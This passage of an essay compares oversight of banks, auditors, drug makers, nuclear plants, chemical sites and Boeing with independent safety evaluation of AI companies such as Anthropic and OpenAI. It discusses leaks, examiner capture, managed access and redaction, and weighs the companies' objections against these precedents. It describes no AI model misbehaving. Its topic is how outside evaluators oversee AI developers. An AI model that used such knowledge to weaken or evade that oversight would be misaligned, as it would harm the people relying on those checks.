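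Hackers then entered the OCC's own email system in June 2023 and reached more than 150,000 messages, as Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* reports. OCC (2025) told bank chief executives that the intruder had used an account with administrator privileges. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the agency information electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). This breach was far worse than either of METR's, even though the OCC has the resources of a government.

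In July 2026 three agencies responded by announcing that examiners could review highly sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to government systems (Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026)). They also promised to tell banks about breaches that threaten such material, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). The bank identifies the documents it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams and detailed results of break-in tests, and the agencies decide whether extra precautions apply (Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of 'highly sensitive' exam materials* (2026)). The same division of labor would suit redactions at AI companies.

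Bank regulators haven't solved the problem of examiners getting too friendly with the banks they inspect. A team of foreign regulators urged the OCC to move its resident examiners out of the biggest banks (American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks*). The OCC later dropped the idea as impractical, citing the cost of offices and the time examiners would lose traveling. It also pointed out that it already rotates examiners between banks (Zacks' *OCC Stops Removal of In-House Examiners*). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) still had no rotation requirement for its case managers in June 2026 (Sanneh 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture': GAO*). Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm audits at Berkeley, criticizes METR for having almost no duty to rotate away from Anthropic and OpenAI. She has a point, but some bank regulators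 don't have a rotation rule either.

Good access and strong powers also don't help if nobody uses them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had seen much of the trouble but hadn't made the bank fix it. More than three years later, an outside investigator was still examining the Federal Reserve's part in this (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

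### Auditors whom the client pays

A publicly traded company hires and pays an accounting firm to check its books. The auditors read contracts, forecasts and board minutes under a professional duty of confidentiality. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts.

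Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and made the lead partner step aside after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The PCAOB is funded by compulsory fees, mostly on public companies, so an audit firm can't cut off its funding. If PCAOB inspectors criticize a firm's quality controls, the criticism stays private for a year and becomes public only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem. An AI evaluator could use the same rule for security weaknesses, which are dangerous to publish before they are fixed.

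The worst leak from the PCAOB let KPMG prepare for its inspections. KPMG had been doing badly in them and hired PCAOB staff, one of whom brought a confidential list of the audits the board planned to inspect. A PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG helped supply later lists. KPMG staff then reviewed the listed audits and improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. Prosecutors charged six people, and in 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had also caught KPMG staff cheating on training exams.

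AI companies mostly worry about evaluators who leave for a rival. The KPMG case suggests that the public should also worry about evaluators who leave for the company under review, because they know which tests are coming. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions and a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation.

PwC Australia's scandal arose from confidential advice to the government rather than an audit. The Australian Treasury consulted a PwC tax partner, Peter Collins, about planned laws against tax avoidance by multinationals. Collins signed confidentiality agreements but passed the plans to colleagues, who used them to win work from companies the laws would affect. The regulator canceled his registration as a tax agent and banned him from reapplying for two years. After the Senate published PwC's internal emails in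 May 2023, the chief executive stepped down, and the firm sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

A confidentiality agreement evidently gives weak protection when the firm that signs it has another business that could profit from the secret. METR and Apollo Research don't build frontier models, but Anthropic has also chosen an evaluator with large commercial interests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding for evaluation would be better, but says it doesn't exist yet. An auditor with a partnership like this with its client would struggle to satisfy US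 independence rules. Anthropic can't easily argue that a small nonprofit is too risky to let in while it brings in a consultancy that advises companies across the economy.

### Drug regulators who know the recipe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees more of a company's secrets than any AI evaluator has seen. To sell a new drug, the maker has to give the FDA its detailed manufacturing method and the data from its trials. An FDA employee who reveals a trade secret can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The FDA also inspects factories, and if an owner refuses an inspection, the drugs made there become illegal to sell.

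Drug makers pay the FDA to review their applications. In fiscal year 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, due whether or not the FDA approved the drug. In return, the agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application for a new kind of drug, or six months for an urgent one. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that review is slow, because the fees pay for more reviewers and the deadlines keep them on schedule. But these deadlines would be too long for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a ten-month review would span nearly three releases.

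The FDA's approach to publication transfers much better. When it approves a new drug, it publishes its own reviewers' analyses with the trade secrets removed. Rivals learn how well the drug works and what worried the reviewers, but not how to make it. Redaction can work when the agency that wrote the report decides what counts as a secret and a court can review the cuts. The FDA's record suggests that Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, was too pessimistic when he told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety."

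When the FDA turned down a drug, it used to keep its letter to the company private and let the company describe it. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these letters with the companies' announcements, which included only about 14% of the FDA's reasons. The agency began publishing the letters in 2025. Anthropic's sentence about its research speed being below "a factor of 2" was a milder case, but there too the public needs the reviewer's own words.

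Criminal penalties haven't kept every FDA employee honest. In 1989 investigators found that several had taken bribes from makers of generic drugs. Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, later used the agency's confidential database to trade shares before approval decisions became public. He made more than $3.7 million and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2012. Liang needed only the timing of a decision, not a drug's formula, and an evaluator who knew when a new AI model was due could trade on that knowledge in much the same way. AI companies could reasonably forbid evaluators from trading in their shares or those of their rivals.

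### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the companies that run America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body funded by its members. About every two years, a team visits each plant, watches people work, questions them and gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. Some team members are engineers on loan from other companies.

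INPO keeps its full reports confidential to encourage staff to admit mistakes. It can't close a plant, but chief executives see how their plants compare with their peers', and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard account, takes its title from every operator's fear that one more accident anywhere would end the industry.

INPO, a private body, couldn't always get plants to improve through persuasion alone. For years it criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the managers did little. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then complained directly to the owner's board, which had a reason to listen now that the plant was closed, and the top executives soon left.

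Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how good INPO's reports are. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked for reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally publish them. Both INPO and the NRC missed a serious fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving a steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the cooling water. The owner paid a $5.45 million fine and later $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC.

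INPO is the best precedent for AI companies that want private, confidential review, and for Musk's idea of letting developers examine each other. But nuclear operators had little to lose by showing each other their control rooms, since most sold electricity in separate regions, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. INPO also works alongside an agency that licenses every reactor and keeps its own inspectors at every plant. Copying the confidential reports without such an agency would leave out the more demanding part of the arrangement.

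### Chemical inspectors and covered equipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors visit ordinary commercial factories to check that nobody is making weapons there. The member states pay for the inspectorate, and the treaty binds its staff to secrecy even after they leave. A state that suspects another member of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country, with very short notice.

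Chemical companies worried that inspectors would see valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this by allowing "managed access" during challenge inspections. The site can put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that what it hid is unrelated to weapons.

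AI companies could adopt this last condition now. Under it, when Anthropic dropped METR's check of how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, it would have had to offer a substitute, perhaps percentages instead of raw figures. OpenAI could still decline to confirm what an engineer told Apollo, but it would have to give Apollo other evidence on the same point.

Companies and governments can also use managed access to restrict inspectors too much. When the United States joined the treaty, it forbade inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad, which makes it harder for other countries to confirm an awkward finding. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, the most intrusive part of the system, so it has been tested only in practice runs.

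Routine inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) mostly check what a country has declared. They oversaw the destruction of the roughly 1,300 metric tons of chemicals that Syria declared in 2013, but Syrian forces still dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. An evaluator who sees only the training runs on a company's list would likewise miss any the company left off. The OPCW is also a target for spies. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers whom it had caught trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a parked car.

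### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees have full access, and trade secrets stay inside the company, but the manufacturer (Boeing, for example) pays the people who approve its work.

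The arrangement goes back decades, and flying became remarkably safe in that time. But in a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. During the same period, Boeing made the 737 MAX's new flight-control software much more powerful, and important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. After the two crashes, Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Of that, $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, and the rest compensated airlines and victims' families. A new law required the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it and banned managers from interfering with them.

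An AI company that relies on its own testers has the same weakness as this system, but without the FAA's oversight. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in September that AI companies can't check their own homework. The internal audit departments that Gomez and colleagues propose would still be useful, because their staff would know the systems well. Those staff would need protection from the managers whose launches they might delay, and an outsider would need to check their work.

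### What doesn't carry over to AI

Almost all these inspectors have government backing, but private AI evaluators don't. Raji calls an audit with no consequences "audit washing". That lack of backing weakens the case that today's reviews are enough. It also weakens the companies' objections, since they resist evaluators who can only write reports, while banks accept examiners who can remove their managers. The companies fairly complain that private evaluators face lighter penalties for leaks than officials do, but Congress could extend the criminal penalties to accredited evaluators.

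The rules for inspecting AI companies are also newer. Bank examiners and accountants work from long manuals, and Hill argues that supervision doesn't work without standards that also restrain the supervisor. Her warning applies mostly to supervisors who have power over the companies they inspect. An evaluator who can only publish findings does less damage with a bad judgment, because the company can publish a response. INPO started visiting plants soon after it was founded and refined its criteria as it went along.

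AI models also change faster than drugs, reactors or airliners. Banking is the closest match in this respect. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, far too fast for a yearly inspection to catch. Regulators keep people on site partly because a bank's condition can change so quickly.

AI companies have the strongest case for being different when they argue that a stolen model is easy to use. A thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them, while one who photographs a drug recipe still needs a factory, trials and a license, and may run into a patent. The owner of the weights also can't get the copy back. But an AI company's incident logs and meeting minutes are no easier to copy than a bank's, and banks show theirs to examiners every day.

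The table sets the companies' objections beside an industry that has dealt with each one.

| Objection | Industry | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers would leak trade secrets | Drugs | Officials read the recipe, face prison for revealing it, and publish their analysis without it |
| Reviewers would see secrets unrelated to safety | Chemicals | The site may cover them but must try to prove its case another way |
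| Reviewers' computers are insecure | Banking | Examiners can read the most sensitive files at the bank |
| Staff would stop speaking freely | Nuclear power | Reports on each plant stay confidential |
| Review takes too long | Drugs | Fees pay for reviewers, who work toward a deadline |
| Findings would help people sue | Banking | Examination reports are secret, and showing legal advice to a supervisor doesn't waive privilege |
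| Regulators should do it instead | Nuclear power | A private institute reviews plants, and a public agency can close them |
| Reviewers aren't independent | Accounting | A public body inspects the auditors, who can't sell most consulting to the same client |
| Only the company's engineers understand the product | Aviation | The regulator approves the employees who check for it, and managers may not interfere |
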